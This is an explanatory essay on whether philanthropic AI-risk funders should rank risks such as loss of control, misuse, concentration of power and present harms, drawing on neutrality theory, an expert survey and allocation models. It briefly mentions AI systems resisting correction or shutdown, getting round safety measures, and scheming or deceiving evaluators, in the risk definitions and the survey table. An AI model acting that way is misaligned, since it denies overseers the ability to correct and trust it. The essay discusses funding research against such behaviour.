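# Should philanthropic funders take positions on which AI risks to prioritise?

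## What does it mean for a funder to take a position on AI risk?

Philanthropic funding for AI risk is money that private donors give to people who study or try to reduce the harm artificial intelligence might do. It goes to university laboratories, think tanks, campaign groups, training programmes and individual researchers. Governments and AI companies also pay for some of this work, but parts of it have no obvious buyer. For example, there is often little commercial reason to produce public data on how fast AI systems improve, according to *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors by Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in the field.

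The field started small. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace much of it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. In 2005 the institute turned to the dangers of such a system, and in those years a few private donors sustained the whole field. Funding is now far larger. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

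The people who decide which AI risk projects get philanthropic money disagree about which dangers matter most. A funder takes a position when it decides that some AI risks, or some ways of reducing them, matter more than others, whether or not it publishes that view. It is neutral when it declines to hold, act on or state such a view. "Funder" covers both the donor, who owns the money, and the grantmaker, who advises on where it should go, and these are often different people.

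### The risks and the ways of reducing them

Four kinds of risk recur in funders' documents. Loss of control means an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, works on this risk by designing safety measures meant to hold even when a model actively tries to get round them. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Coefficient has supported LAB-Bench, a set of tests that evaluators run on advanced models before release to gauge biological risk.

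Concentration of power is a risk even if AI does exactly what its owners want, because those owners, whether a company, a government or a small group, may gain economic and military power that nobody else can check. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals with a deadline in October 2026, lists this danger alongside weapons and misaligned AI as an extreme risk of a fast transition. The call seeks work on countries outside the United States and China, so a suitable project might examine how the Netherlands or Japan could use its place in the chip supply chain to influence how the two leading countries build advanced systems.

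Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and harm to workers. A typical project would audit hiring software to see whether it marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Funders were already supporting this kind of work in 2017. Observer reports that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman put $10 million that year into a fund for the ethics and governance of AI, which backed research on bias and accountability.

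The borders between these families leak. A criminal who clones a voice to rob a pensioner is misusing AI and doing present harm at once. *Managing AI Risks* (2023) puts the amplification of social injustice in the same list as much larger dangers, and urges preparation for both. Campos and Schiff divide the people involved into an AI ethics community, which concentrates on matters like bias and transparency, and an extreme-risk community, which concentrates on catastrophe and human extinction. They then concede that the division misdescribes many individuals, since both camps worry about privacy, manipulation and lost jobs. (Whether money for one camp comes at the expense of the other is a live dispute.)

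Funders can address each of these risks in several ways. Technical research tests or changes the AI systems themselves. Coefficient, for example, has backed Theorem, a start-up developing ways to prove mathematically that code written by AI does what it should. Policy research examines what a rule could achieve and how to enforce it. With Coefficient's support, think tanks such as RAND have done this for controls built into computer chips. Political advocacy aims to persuade legislators and the public to adopt a rule. PauseAI Global campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, and its 2026 awards through the Survival and Flourishing Fund total about $1.5 million. A fourth approach is training. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, but this is its own figure and doesn't show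 how many would have done so anyway.

### Four levels at which a funder can commit itself

A funder can take a position on which AI risks it will consider at all, which of those it will fund first when money is short, which approaches it will back over others, and which laws or policies it will support publicly. People who argue about whether funders should "take a position" often mean only one of these, and a funder's position on one determines less about its position on the others than one might expect.

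A hypothetical laboratory in Lisbon asks a funder for $200,000 to test whether voice-cloning models can be used to defraud elderly people on a large scale. It will publish the test, and it also wants to send two staff to Brussels to argue that the European Union should make the test compulsory.

Funder A considers every AI risk without ranking them but pays only for technical research, so it funds the test but not the trip. Funder B also considers every risk and will pay for any approach, but it ranks extreme risks first. The application on fraud is therefore eligible but loses to a proposal on engineered pathogens from a less experienced team. Funder C ranks nothing, accepts any approach and has publicly endorsed compulsory testing. It funds everything, and may be keener on the trip than on the test.

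All three could truthfully write on their websites that they welcome applications on any risk from AI, because an open scope commits them to little. When good applications exceed the budget, the lowest-ranked risks get nothing. For the laboratory in Lisbon, the main difference between a low rank and outright exclusion is that with a low rank it still spends time applying. A commitment to one approach can also create a ranking of risks. A funder that pays only for technical research will probably support more work on loss of control than on the surveillance of warehouse staff, because the remedies for workplace surveillance are mostly legal.

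Real programmes also combine openness on some questions with commitment on others. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient in late 2025) left the subject open but chose an approach in its programme *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The programme covers many fields, from technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to the economics of AI. In each field, it primarily funds projects that build the field's capacity rather than direct work.

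By contrast, a 2026 Coefficient call described in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) offers $10–30 million for work on how advanced AI will affect health, jobs and policy in poorer countries, rather than on human extinction. The call excludes proposals to build an AI tool for a particular health problem.

### Cause neutrality

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Campos and Schiff date the name to a group of Oxford academics in 2011, and the movement's members have given and directed much of the money for work on extreme risks. Many of them describe themselves as "cause neutral", a phrase that is easily misunderstood. They mean that a donor should choose a cause by the evidence on how much good a gift will do there, rather than by personal ties. On this view, a woman whose father died of cancer has no special reason to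 fund cancer research if the same money would save more lives through malaria nets.

Cause neutrality is a rule for ranking causes. A cause-neutral donor starts with no favourite, but if the comparison clearly favours one cause, she may give everything to it. Coefficient Giving, for example, compares causes as different as farm animal welfare and vaccine research, and still takes a definite view within AI. It writes that most of the highest-impact philanthropic work on the AI transition aims at preventing worst-case catastrophes.

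A foundation can also be neutral about which AI risks to prioritise without being cause neutral. If its founder's will restricts it to workers' rights, for example, it could still decline to say whether biased hiring software or mass unemployment is the graver threat to workers.

### Who the main funders are in late 2026

Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It holds and distributes the couple's money (about $10 billion in assets, by Observer's account), while Coefficient Giving researches and recommends the grants. Good Ventures has said it employs no full-time staff and relies on outside advisers. Coefficient has funded AI safety since 2015, and its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* sets out a strategy against worst-case risks. Coefficient's grants aim to improve public knowledge of what AI systems can do, develop technical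 and policy safeguards, and bring more people and institutions into the field.

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures do not hold identical positions. Coefficient says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. Other donors can take these up with Coefficient's advice. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains the change of name as a sign that it increasingly works for several donors.

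The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds, chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. Tallinn publishes his own priorities, which include public policies such as liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. The assessors who judge applications can still recommend projects outside his list, and the fund says they sometimes do. In 2026, the fund also gave two groups of assessors separate briefs, one on avoiding concentrations of authority and one on using AI to empower the disempowered, with $2–4 million for each. The main round as a whole came to $63.64 million, far above the fund's estimate of $14–28 million, with Moskovitz as a second donor.

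The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to make early, mostly small grants and to prioritise technical safety and governance, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It may also fund work on other questions, such as whether AI systems could be sentient, but EA Funds expects this work to receive a small minority of grants. On its *Transformative AI Fund* page, EA Funds tells donors that anyone who doubts that AI will be especially transformative, or that it poses significant risks, should probably give elsewhere.

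Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, but it also runs two funds, one for advanced AI and one for "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems might have interests that count morally. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit whose AI work focuses on preventing misuse, on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between advanced systems. It is Astralis's partner in the call on middle powers. Longview and Macroscopic work with far less money than Coefficient but are growing quickly.

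The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, promised in March 2026 to grant $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). Its programmes mix the families of risk more than most funders' do. They cover life sciences, economic disruption and support for communities, plus a strand it calls AI resilience, which includes biological and computer security, model safety and the effect of AI on young people.

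Humanity AI comes from a different tradition of giving. The MacArthur Foundation, Omidyar Network and eight other foundations launched it in October 2025 with a plan to spend $500 million over five years. Its priorities are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security, and its theme is that ordinary people should have a say in what AI becomes. Focusing on these areas rather than making human extinction the main concern is also a position, though the foundations would be more likely to call it a mission.

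### How a grant gets decided

A grant usually begins either with a call for proposals, in which the funder describes the work it wants and invites anyone suitable to apply, or with the funder's staff looking for people to fund. What applicants must do varies a good deal between calls. Astralis expects the first form to take under an hour, and aims to reply within four weeks and decide within eight. For its 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words and then invited the stronger applicants to write a full proposal. A round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months. Applicants normally have to win a quick preliminary award first, and a panel of assessors then compares the applications by combining their separate judgements.

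Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself. Its *Grantmaking Process* sets out five stages. A member of staff, the investigator, spots a promising person or organisation, has a first conversation and sends senior colleagues a short note. If they agree, an investigation follows. It typically lasts one to three months and takes around 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. The investigator then writes up the case for senior staff to approve, which often takes only a week or two. Next, the recommendation goes to Good Ventures or another partner that holds the money, for legal checks and formal approval. Payment follows, with occasional check-ins on progress.

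A funder with a firm position can still pay for some projects that its leaders doubt. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes a "50/40/10 rule" for programme officers, the specialists who run each area. Senior staff should understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking, and should be able to imagine supporting at least 90% of it if they knew more. The remaining 10% can go to grants that meet neither standard.

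A funder's position has more influence when its staff search for projects than when it takes open applications, because the staff's view of what ought to exist shapes the list before any applicant appears. The announcement of the Transformative AI Fund makes this case for open applications, which it says find "projects nobody thought to ask for". But an open call doesn't help if nobody applies. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* asks people, on Coefficient's behalf, to start projects it already wants, such as advocacy in neglected countries and better security software for AI developers, because funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support.

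The donor's own view also has most of its effect early. Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's senior staff have conditionally approved went on to receive money, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked for the cancellation or delay. A donor who hardly ever refuses at the last stage presumably still has preferences. Good Ventures' reluctance to fund certain conservative policy groups, for instance, would affect a Coefficient investigator's much earlier decisions about which donor to approach or whether to write the first note.

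## Can a funder be neutral at all?

A funder that never sets out to rank AI risks can still end up ranking them through the grants it makes. Suppose a grantmaker with $2 million takes no view on which risks matter most and receives 100 applications for $200,000 each, so it can fund ten. Its call for proposals has to define AI risk, and if the definition covers accidents but not job losses, labour economists will not apply. It also has to choose assessors, and a computer scientist and an employment lawyer will notice different flaws in the same proposal. Finally, it has to decide what counts as success. Judging the applications by whether they "could help prevent a catastrophe" would produce a very different order from judging them by whether they "will produce a usable result within a year".

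This argument refutes any funder's claim to be neutral about everything, but few funders make that claim. Political philosophers have long had a similar debate about whether a government should stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, points out that people often choose neutrality for reasons that are not neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral in the quarrel. Similarly, a funder can decide that AI deserves its money more than malaria does and that incompetent teams deserve none, and still treat competent applications on engineered pathogens the same as those on loss of control. So it makes more sense to ask what a funder is neutral between, and in what respect.

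### Speech, effect, justification and procedure

A funder is neutral in speech if it publishes no view on which AI risks to prioritise. This tells applicants very little, because a silent funder may rank the risks as firmly as an outspoken one. Applicants would then have to guess the ranking from past grants, or learn it by having their applications rejected.

Neutrality of effect, the most demanding kind, requires that no view g gains from what the funder does. Patten rejects this standard for governments because almost nothing they do could meet it. Even laws that protect basic freedoms disadvantage dull and unpopular ways of living, which lose followers once people can leave. Most defenders of state neutrality set the standard aside for similar reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, though the philosopher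 Steven Wall has argued that they do so too quickly. A grantmaker has even less hope of meeting it. If it pays a team to measure the risk of AI-designed weapons, that subject gains a published result, some experienced researchers and a stronger application next year. To cancel the advantage, the funder would have to help every rival subject by the same amount, and it's hard to see why a donor would want that.

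A funder is neutral in its justification if it relies only on reasons that all sides could accept. The encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the political version, which holds that a state should not justify its actions by ideas of the good about which reasonable people disagree. Grantmakers have many reasons that pass this test, such as that the team has done similar work before, the budget is realistic, or nobody else will pay. But after applying these reasons, grantmakers usually still have more good applications than grants.

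A rule can also favour one side even when everyone accepts the reason for it. Patten imagines legislators who have no idea whether the majority religion is true, but make it the official religion to strengthen the state's authority. Most people would still say that they have taken its side. A funder could do the same by backing only projects with results that outsiders can check within a year. Everybody likes checkable results, but the rule would favour tests of AI models over nearly all work on the concentration of power.

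A funder can treat every AI risk alike for a reason that is not neutral. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* discusses Charles Larmore's complaint that John Stuart Mill's principles treat different ways of life alike but rest on the value of individuality, which many people dispute. Similarly, a donor might accept proposals on any AI risk because she thinks the experts are overconfident. Her rule would treat the risks alike, but the experts would reject her reason for it.

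The remaining kind is neutrality of procedure, in which the rules favour no view. Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, comes closest to it. He asks whether the state gives rival ways of life equal help, whatever the results, and illustrates the idea with a philanthropist who has two worthy projects. Equal treatment means giving each project the same amount of money, rather than whatever amounts would make them similarly successful.

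Patten then describes a town that opens a playing field to any team sport. Many people want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket, so the softball players get their games and the cricketers never have enough people for a team. He still considers the town neutral, because both groups had the same right to use the field.

A grantmaker can attain this kind of neutrality, within a range of projects that it has already chosen. It must also choose what to treat equally. The same rule for each applicant, each dollar requested or each type of risk would lead to different grants. (Even splits between risks depend on who draws up the list of risks.)

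It is less clear whether a private funder *ought* to be neutral, because the argument for state neutrality depends heavily on compulsion. Patten objects to a town building an expensive lacrosse centre from general taxes, since people with no interest in lacrosse have to pay for it. He says explicitly that the duty of neutrality does not apply to individuals in the same way. Some philosophers consider the duty weak even for governments. Mang argues in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* that spending tax money on worthwhile pursuits coerces people only indirectly and need not be unfair to anyone. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn don't tax anybody, so a rejected applicant who objects to their priorities has a weaker complaint than a taxpayer who objects to funding the lacrosse centre.

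Public funding of the arts is the closest case to grantmaking in this literature. Some liberals object that it favours certain ways of life. *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* (2024) argues that grants chosen for diversity can avoid this objection because they build a shared cultural literacy in which every citizen has an interest. An AI funder could similarly pay for things that people of all views use, such as computing time for universities or a public record of AI failures. It still wouldn't be fully neutral. Data on how fast AI systems improve, for example, are more useful to someone who fears a sudden loss of control than to someone who wants to know why a welfare office's software rejects disabled claimants.

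The Stanford entry also describes a narrower principle, which Wall proposed in 2010. If reason cannot rank two ideals as better or worse, a state that promotes the good should support both even-handedly, but it may still refuse to support worthless ones. This suits a funder better than blanket neutrality, because the funder can compare risks first and be neutral only where the comparison fails. But many disagreements about AI risk are about facts, not ideals. Two assessors may both think extinction would be terrible and differ only on whether a model is likely to resist correction. Better experiments could help settle that question, so a funder that stays neutral because it doesn't know the answer should expect to stop being neutral when it learns more.

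### Procedures that promise neutrality

A lottery seems the obvious choice for a funder that can only be neutral in its procedures, but how it divides the money depends on who applies. Assessors discard the weak applications and draw the winners at random from the rest. Suppose 60 applications qualify, 48 on extreme risks and 12 on present harms, and there is money for ten. On average, eight winners will work on extreme risks and two on present harms. If a donor's training programme produces another 48 qualified applicants on extreme risks the next year, present harms can expect about one grant instead of two, even though nobody involved has changed their views.

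A lottery gives each applicant the same chance, but the most common subject in the pool will probably get the most money. The pool depends on who heard about the call, who had the resources to apply and which subjects earlier donors supported. Applicants could also improve their odds by splitting one project into four, unless the funder has a rule against it. A lottery makes most sense when assessors can't tell which of the qualified applications is best, because otherwise it ignores what they know.

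Peer review is a better way to use such knowledge, at least within a subject. Specialists in cryptography can usually tell a good cryptography proposal from a bad one. But suppose a cryptographer gives eight out of ten to a project on chip security and a sociologist gives seven to an audit of hiring software. The funder can't learn from these scores whether secure chips matter more than fair hiring. Someone still has to compare the two subjects, either directly or, in effect, by deciding how many cryptographers and sociologists sit on the panel. Some funders deliberately choose assessors with different outlooks. New subjects are at a disadvantage because they have few established specialists to speak up for them.

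Participatory grantmaking lets the people whom grants are meant to help make the funding decisions. In July 2023, leaders from the Ford, James Irvine and other foundations urged funders serious about racial equity to cede power to these people and to nonprofits (*Following Court Ruling, Foundation Officials Urge Sharing Power With Grantees*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). These leaders had already chosen racial equity as the goal and recommended participation as a way to reach it.

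Participation doesn't make an AI funder neutral, whatever its democratic merits, because the funder must decide whom to invite. It can find warehouse workers who resent surveillance software, but no obvious group could represent everyone whom human extinction would affect, including people not yet born. A panel of people whom AI has already harmed would probably prioritise present harms, and the funder would know this when it invited them.

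### What an expert survey can settle

A grantmaker could instead ask experts to rank the options and follow their answers. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues produced such a ranking in *Expert Survey* (2025) for technical research on the reliability and security of AI. They divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, starting with those who had written key papers in each area. Fifty-three took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated from one to five how far they agreed with two statements about each area.

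One statement, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The other, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra money over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table gives the five highest scores, with the number of people who rated each area in brackets.

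| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
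| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous abilities, while traditional machine-learning theory came near the bottom. All but one respondent rated at least one area four or higher on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal that there is useful work to fund. It may be, but respondents were rating their own specialities, and the survey was anonymous, so nobody could check whether they favoured their own research.

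The numbers of ratings are also very small. The researchers dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either scale, and the top area's importance score is based on ratings from only three people. If one of them had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area's promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.83 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

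More respondents would fix that problem but wouldn't make the ranking neutral, because it also depended a good deal on the definitions. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage. Hiring software that wrongly rejects thousands of people causes no deaths, and the damage is hard to price, so research on it is at a disadvantage. Voice-cloning fraud might qualify if someone added up the losses worldwide. The threshold isn't especially useful to people who worry mainly about extinction either, since an accident that kills 150 people and the end of humanity both exceed it.

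O'Brien and colleagues also left out governance and research on social factors to keep the survey to a single kind of intervention. The Lisbon laboratory's trip to Brussels therefore could not have appeared on the list, however highly the experts thought of it. And the $10 million limit counted against expensive work. Controlling who can access AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and a donor with $200 million and ten years might reasonably put it near the top.

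O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that any definition would affect the results, and that concerns such as privacy and fairness may be underrepresented because the sample included many machine-learning academics. The survey is a sensible place to start for a funder that has already decided to spend around $10 million on technical work against large-scale harm, but the funder can't use it to judge whether that decision was right.

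### Does a university's restraint suit a funder?

Some institutions have tried to stay neutral by not speaking as institutions. The best-known statement of this policy is the University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967), written by a committee of seven chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven. The questions the committee reviewed included whether the university should give male students' class ranks to the military draft authorities.

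The committee argued that a university exists to discover, improve and spread knowledge, and that individual professors and students do that work, which includes criticising society. The university is the "home and sponsor of critics" and should not become the critic itself. It cannot reach a collective view on a political question without censuring the members who disagree. The committee therefore set a heavy presumption against official opinions and collective action on political and social issues, and insisted that individuals remain free to say and do as they liked.

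The report allowed two exceptions. A university should defend itself against threats to free inquiry. It also can't avoid acting as an institution when it owns property, receives money or awards honours, and in rare cases these activities may conflict so badly with important social values that it has to weigh the consequences. One member, the economist George Stigler, objected to the second exception. He wanted the university to conduct its business honourably and never use that business to promote any moral or political value. The disagreement has had practical consequences. Kalven, the chairman's son, recounts that some four decades later he was sought out by students who wanted the university to sell its shares in companies doing business in Sudan. The students and the university both relied on his father's report.

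The second exception covers everything a grantmaker does. A university occasionally has to decide what to do with its shares, but a foundation's work consists of decisions about money, and every grant is an institutional act in the sense the committee meant. Stigler's stricter rule doesn't help, because a funder that refused to promote any value with its money would have no grounds for choosing medical research over any other use of it.

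The worry about censuring a minority is also harder to apply to funders. In a university, the people who would suffer under an official position also do the university's thinking. A funder has few programme staff, and most of them joined knowing what it cares about. Some funders leave room for dissent anyway, as Coefficient Giving does with its 50/40/10 rule.

But grantees do much of the thinking that a funder pays for, and they are in a weaker position than professors. If a funder announces that voice cloning is a grave danger, the team in Lisbon may hesitate to publish evidence that it is mostly harmless. This is close to what the committee feared, and it's a good reason for a funder to say little about the answers it hopes for. But it isn't a reason to hide which questions the funder will pay for, because applicants need to know that and hiding it wouldn't protect anyone's freedom of inquiry.

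### Pluralism between funders

Six leaders of American philanthropy took a different approach in April 2023, defending what they called philanthropic pluralism in *We Disagree on Many Things, but We Speak With One Voice* (Dill, Enright and colleagues, 2023). Their views differed sharply. Darren Walker ran the Ford Foundation, which works against inequality, while Elise Westhoff ran the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association that promotes personal responsibility and distrusts government programmes. All six complained that funders faced pressure to pledge allegiance to one narrow set of opinions or another.

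Walker, Dill and colleagues list five principles for funders on the Ford Foundation's website. Funders may take programmatic or public positions according to their own best judgement, and others may challenge a position but not the legitimacy of holding it. Funders should assume good intentions in those they disagree with, argue about substance instead of attacking people, and treat disagreement with respect. They should also reject attempts to restrict what donors may lawfully support. None of the principles requires a funder to be neutral. The signatories expect variety to come from many funders each pursuing their own mission.

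Buchanan (2023), in *Who Is Threatening ‘Philanthropic Freedom?’*, replied that he couldn't tell what the threat was, because the signatories never named one. He heads CEP and disclosed that Ford is one of its clients and funders. He agreed that donors should be free to choose their causes, but saw no reason to spare them criticism, even of their legitimacy. He also argued that some questions don't have two respectable sides, and gave the Rockefeller Foundation's past support for eugenics as an example.

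Nonprofit AF's *Philanthropy’s equivalent of “All Lives Matter”* was harsher and accused the signatories of treating all giving as equally good. That isn't quite fair, since they had written that not all social and political agendas are morally equivalent. The objection is stronger against their first principle, because if some agendas are worse than others, it is odd to put the legitimacy of holding them beyond question.

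Nonprofit Quarterly's later article *A Framework for Philanthropic Pluralism* criticises the idea itself. It accepts that freedom for donors supports open debate, but denies that it gives society the other benefits of pluralism, such as a stronger democracy. Rich donors may disagree about a great deal and still share an interest in keeping things roughly as they are. In AI, twenty funders with twenty different rankings of the risks might all overlook the same one, such as a risk that their investments in AI companies make awkward to discuss.

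The defenders mostly replied that they had asked for less than their critics thought. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy’s Divisions Reflect America’s Politics — Not Its People* (2023) argued that nearly all Americans support free expression, civility and respect, and that the outcry showed how partisan philanthropy had become. Joanne Florino of Philanthropy Roundtable replied to another critic in *Florino Pushes Back on Craig Kennedy’s Objection to Pluralism Op-Ed*. She wrote that her organisation's values "are not neutral" and that it had never hidden this. She added that supporting donors' freedom meant supporting her critic's right to complain about how others use it.

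Two years after Buchanan asked who was threatening donors, the answer was clearer. In 2025 three foundation presidents, alarmed by the Trump administration's demands on universities, law firms and the media, wrote a statement defending donors' right to give according to "our own distinct values". The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that nearly 700 foundation leaders had signed it by mid-June.

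Florino's position is consistent, and an AI funder could adopt it without pretending to be neutral. The funder could publish its ranking, fund accordingly and leave the risks it ranks low to donors who rank them higher. This works only if those donors exist and have enough money. A laboratory that studies discrimination gains little from Coefficient Giving's respect for other funders' priorities if none of those funders has a budget for its work.

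## Is it better to back one ranking or to split the money?

A funder that has ranked the AI risks still has to decide whether to put all its money into the top risk or give that risk the largest share and spread the rest. Two funders with the same beliefs about AI could choose differently, because the choice also depends on how quickly extra money stops being useful and how much each funder trusts its own judgement.

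### The case for following a ranking

The main reason to rank risks is that fields may differ in marginal value, the good an extra dollar does given what a field already has. Suppose a funder has $1 million left and thinks it would do twice as much good in research on loss of control as in research on misuse. By that estimate, an even split would do three quarters as much good as giving it all to research on loss of control. The split would help misuse researchers, but the funder's aim is to reduce risk, and it doesn't owe each field a share.

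Specialising also makes staff better at the job. Three grantmakers who all work on one risk soon know the serious teams and the ideas that have already failed, and they can catch each other's mistakes. If each covers a different risk, none of them can properly question a colleague's recommendation. But specialists become attached to their subjects. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in January 2018 that it chose some of its work partly out of inertia and because specialist staff preferred it.

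Applicants benefit too, provided the funder publishes its ranking. The Lisbon laboratory, for example, could skip a funder that puts engineered pathogens first and apply elsewhere. A ranking also gives young researchers some idea of which subjects they could earn a salary working on, which matters in a field with few other funders.

These are good reasons to have a ranking, but they leave open how unequal the grants should be.

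### A worked example

The answer depends mostly on diminishing returns, as a simple model with illustrative figures can show. A funder has $100 million to divide between two risks, A and B, and gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3.

If value is linear in money, every extra million does as much good as the one before. The total is then 0.7 x_A + 0.3 x_B, where x_A and x_B are the millions spent on each risk. Giving everything to A produces 70 units of value, a 70/30 split produces 58 and an even split produces 50. The whole budget should therefore go to A, even if the weights were 0.51 and 0.49.

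Most fields run out of good projects, so a curve that flattens is more realistic. A convenient one is w_A ln(x_A) + w_B ln(x_B), where w_A and w_B are the weights, x_A and x_B are the amounts spent on each risk, and ln is the natural logarithm. On this curve, doubling the funding for a risk adds the same amount of good whether the money goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $50 million to $100 million. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the next million does good in proportion to 0.7/x_A if spent on A and 0.3/x_B if spent on B. The funder gains by moving money to the risk with the higher value until the two are equal. This happens when A has $70 million and B has $30 million, so the best split matches the weights.

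The right split also depends on what other donors give, because returns diminish as the total funding for a risk grows. If others already give A $60 million and B nothing, the two risks will receive $160 million in total, which a 70/30 split divides into $112 million for A and $48 million for B. This funder should therefore give $52 million to A and $48 million to B. If others gave A more than about $233 million, the funder should give all its money to B even though it still thinks A matters more than twice as much, so its grants would be a misleading guide to its priorities.

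Small donors should rarely split their money. In a field that already receives millions, a $100,000 gift can't noticeably reduce how much good the next dollar does. Returns on a gift that size are nearly constant, so all of it should go wherever the next dollar does the most good.

Large funders who disagree may not need to split their money either. Suppose two funders have $100 million each, and each adjusts to what the other gives. One weights A and B 70/30, and the other weights them 30/70. The first ends up giving everything to A and the second gives everything to B, though each would have divided its money if it were the only funder. The combined money is split evenly, and each funder needs only one team of specialists.

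Now suppose the funder may have the weights the wrong way round, so that B really deserves 0.7. A 70/30 split does as much good as an even split of $109 million if the funder's ranking is right, but only as much as an even split of $77 million if it is wrong. On the logarithmic scale, the possible loss is about three times the possible gain, so 70/30 beats an even split only when the funder is more than about 76% sure of its ranking.

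But the funder isn't limited to those two options, and the best policy is to split by *expected* weights. At 76% confidence, the expected weight on A is 0.76 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.3, which is about 0.60, so the funder should give $60 million to A and $40 million to B. At 90% confidence it should give $66 million and $34 million. Doubt moves the best split towards the middle but reaches an even split only when the funder has no idea which risk matters more. (If value were linear, 51% confidence would be enough to justify giving everything to A.)

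Several of the model's simplifications could change these figures substantially. The logarithm makes the first dollar for any risk infinitely valuable, so the funder must always give something to every risk, even an implausible one. The model also ignores fixed costs. A laboratory that needs $5 million to open gains nothing from $1 million, so a funder that spreads its money thinly could pay towards several laboratories that never open. The model assumes that competent applicants exist for both risks and that no grant does harm. It holds other donors' gifts fixed, although they may give more or less once this funder arrives. Its weights also assume that one unit can measure the good done on both risks, which many people who favour splitting deny.

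### Karnofsky's case for worldview diversification

Holden Karnofsky, then the executive director of Open Philanthropy, made the case for splitting in a December 2016 essay that still underlies Coefficient Giving's policy. He was writing about whole causes, such as global health, farm animals and catastrophic risks. He used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, which can include beliefs about facts, morality and how to reason when little is certain. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal shares.

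Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of about 100 years of hen life.

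A donor who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's would conclude that the hen campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. One who values people 100 times as much would still prefer the hens by a factor of 100, while one who thinks hens don't suffer in a way that matters would give them nothing. The two causes are roughly equal only if the value of a hen is within a narrow range, which would be a strange coincidence. So one worldview is probably far better than another, and a donor who wants to do the most good on average should apparently back her best guess. She may achieve nothing, but for a charity that isn't equivalent to going bankrupt.

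His first reply was that returns diminish. For causes like farm animal welfare and AI risk, he guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice the good at the relevant margin. (Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* gives donors the same figure.) He then imagined splitting a budget into ten equal shares among ten worldviews, where one share does 5X good in the best worldview and X in each of the other nine. Putting all ten shares into the best worldview would do twice 5X, or 10X, while giving each worldview one share would do 5X plus 9X, or 14X.

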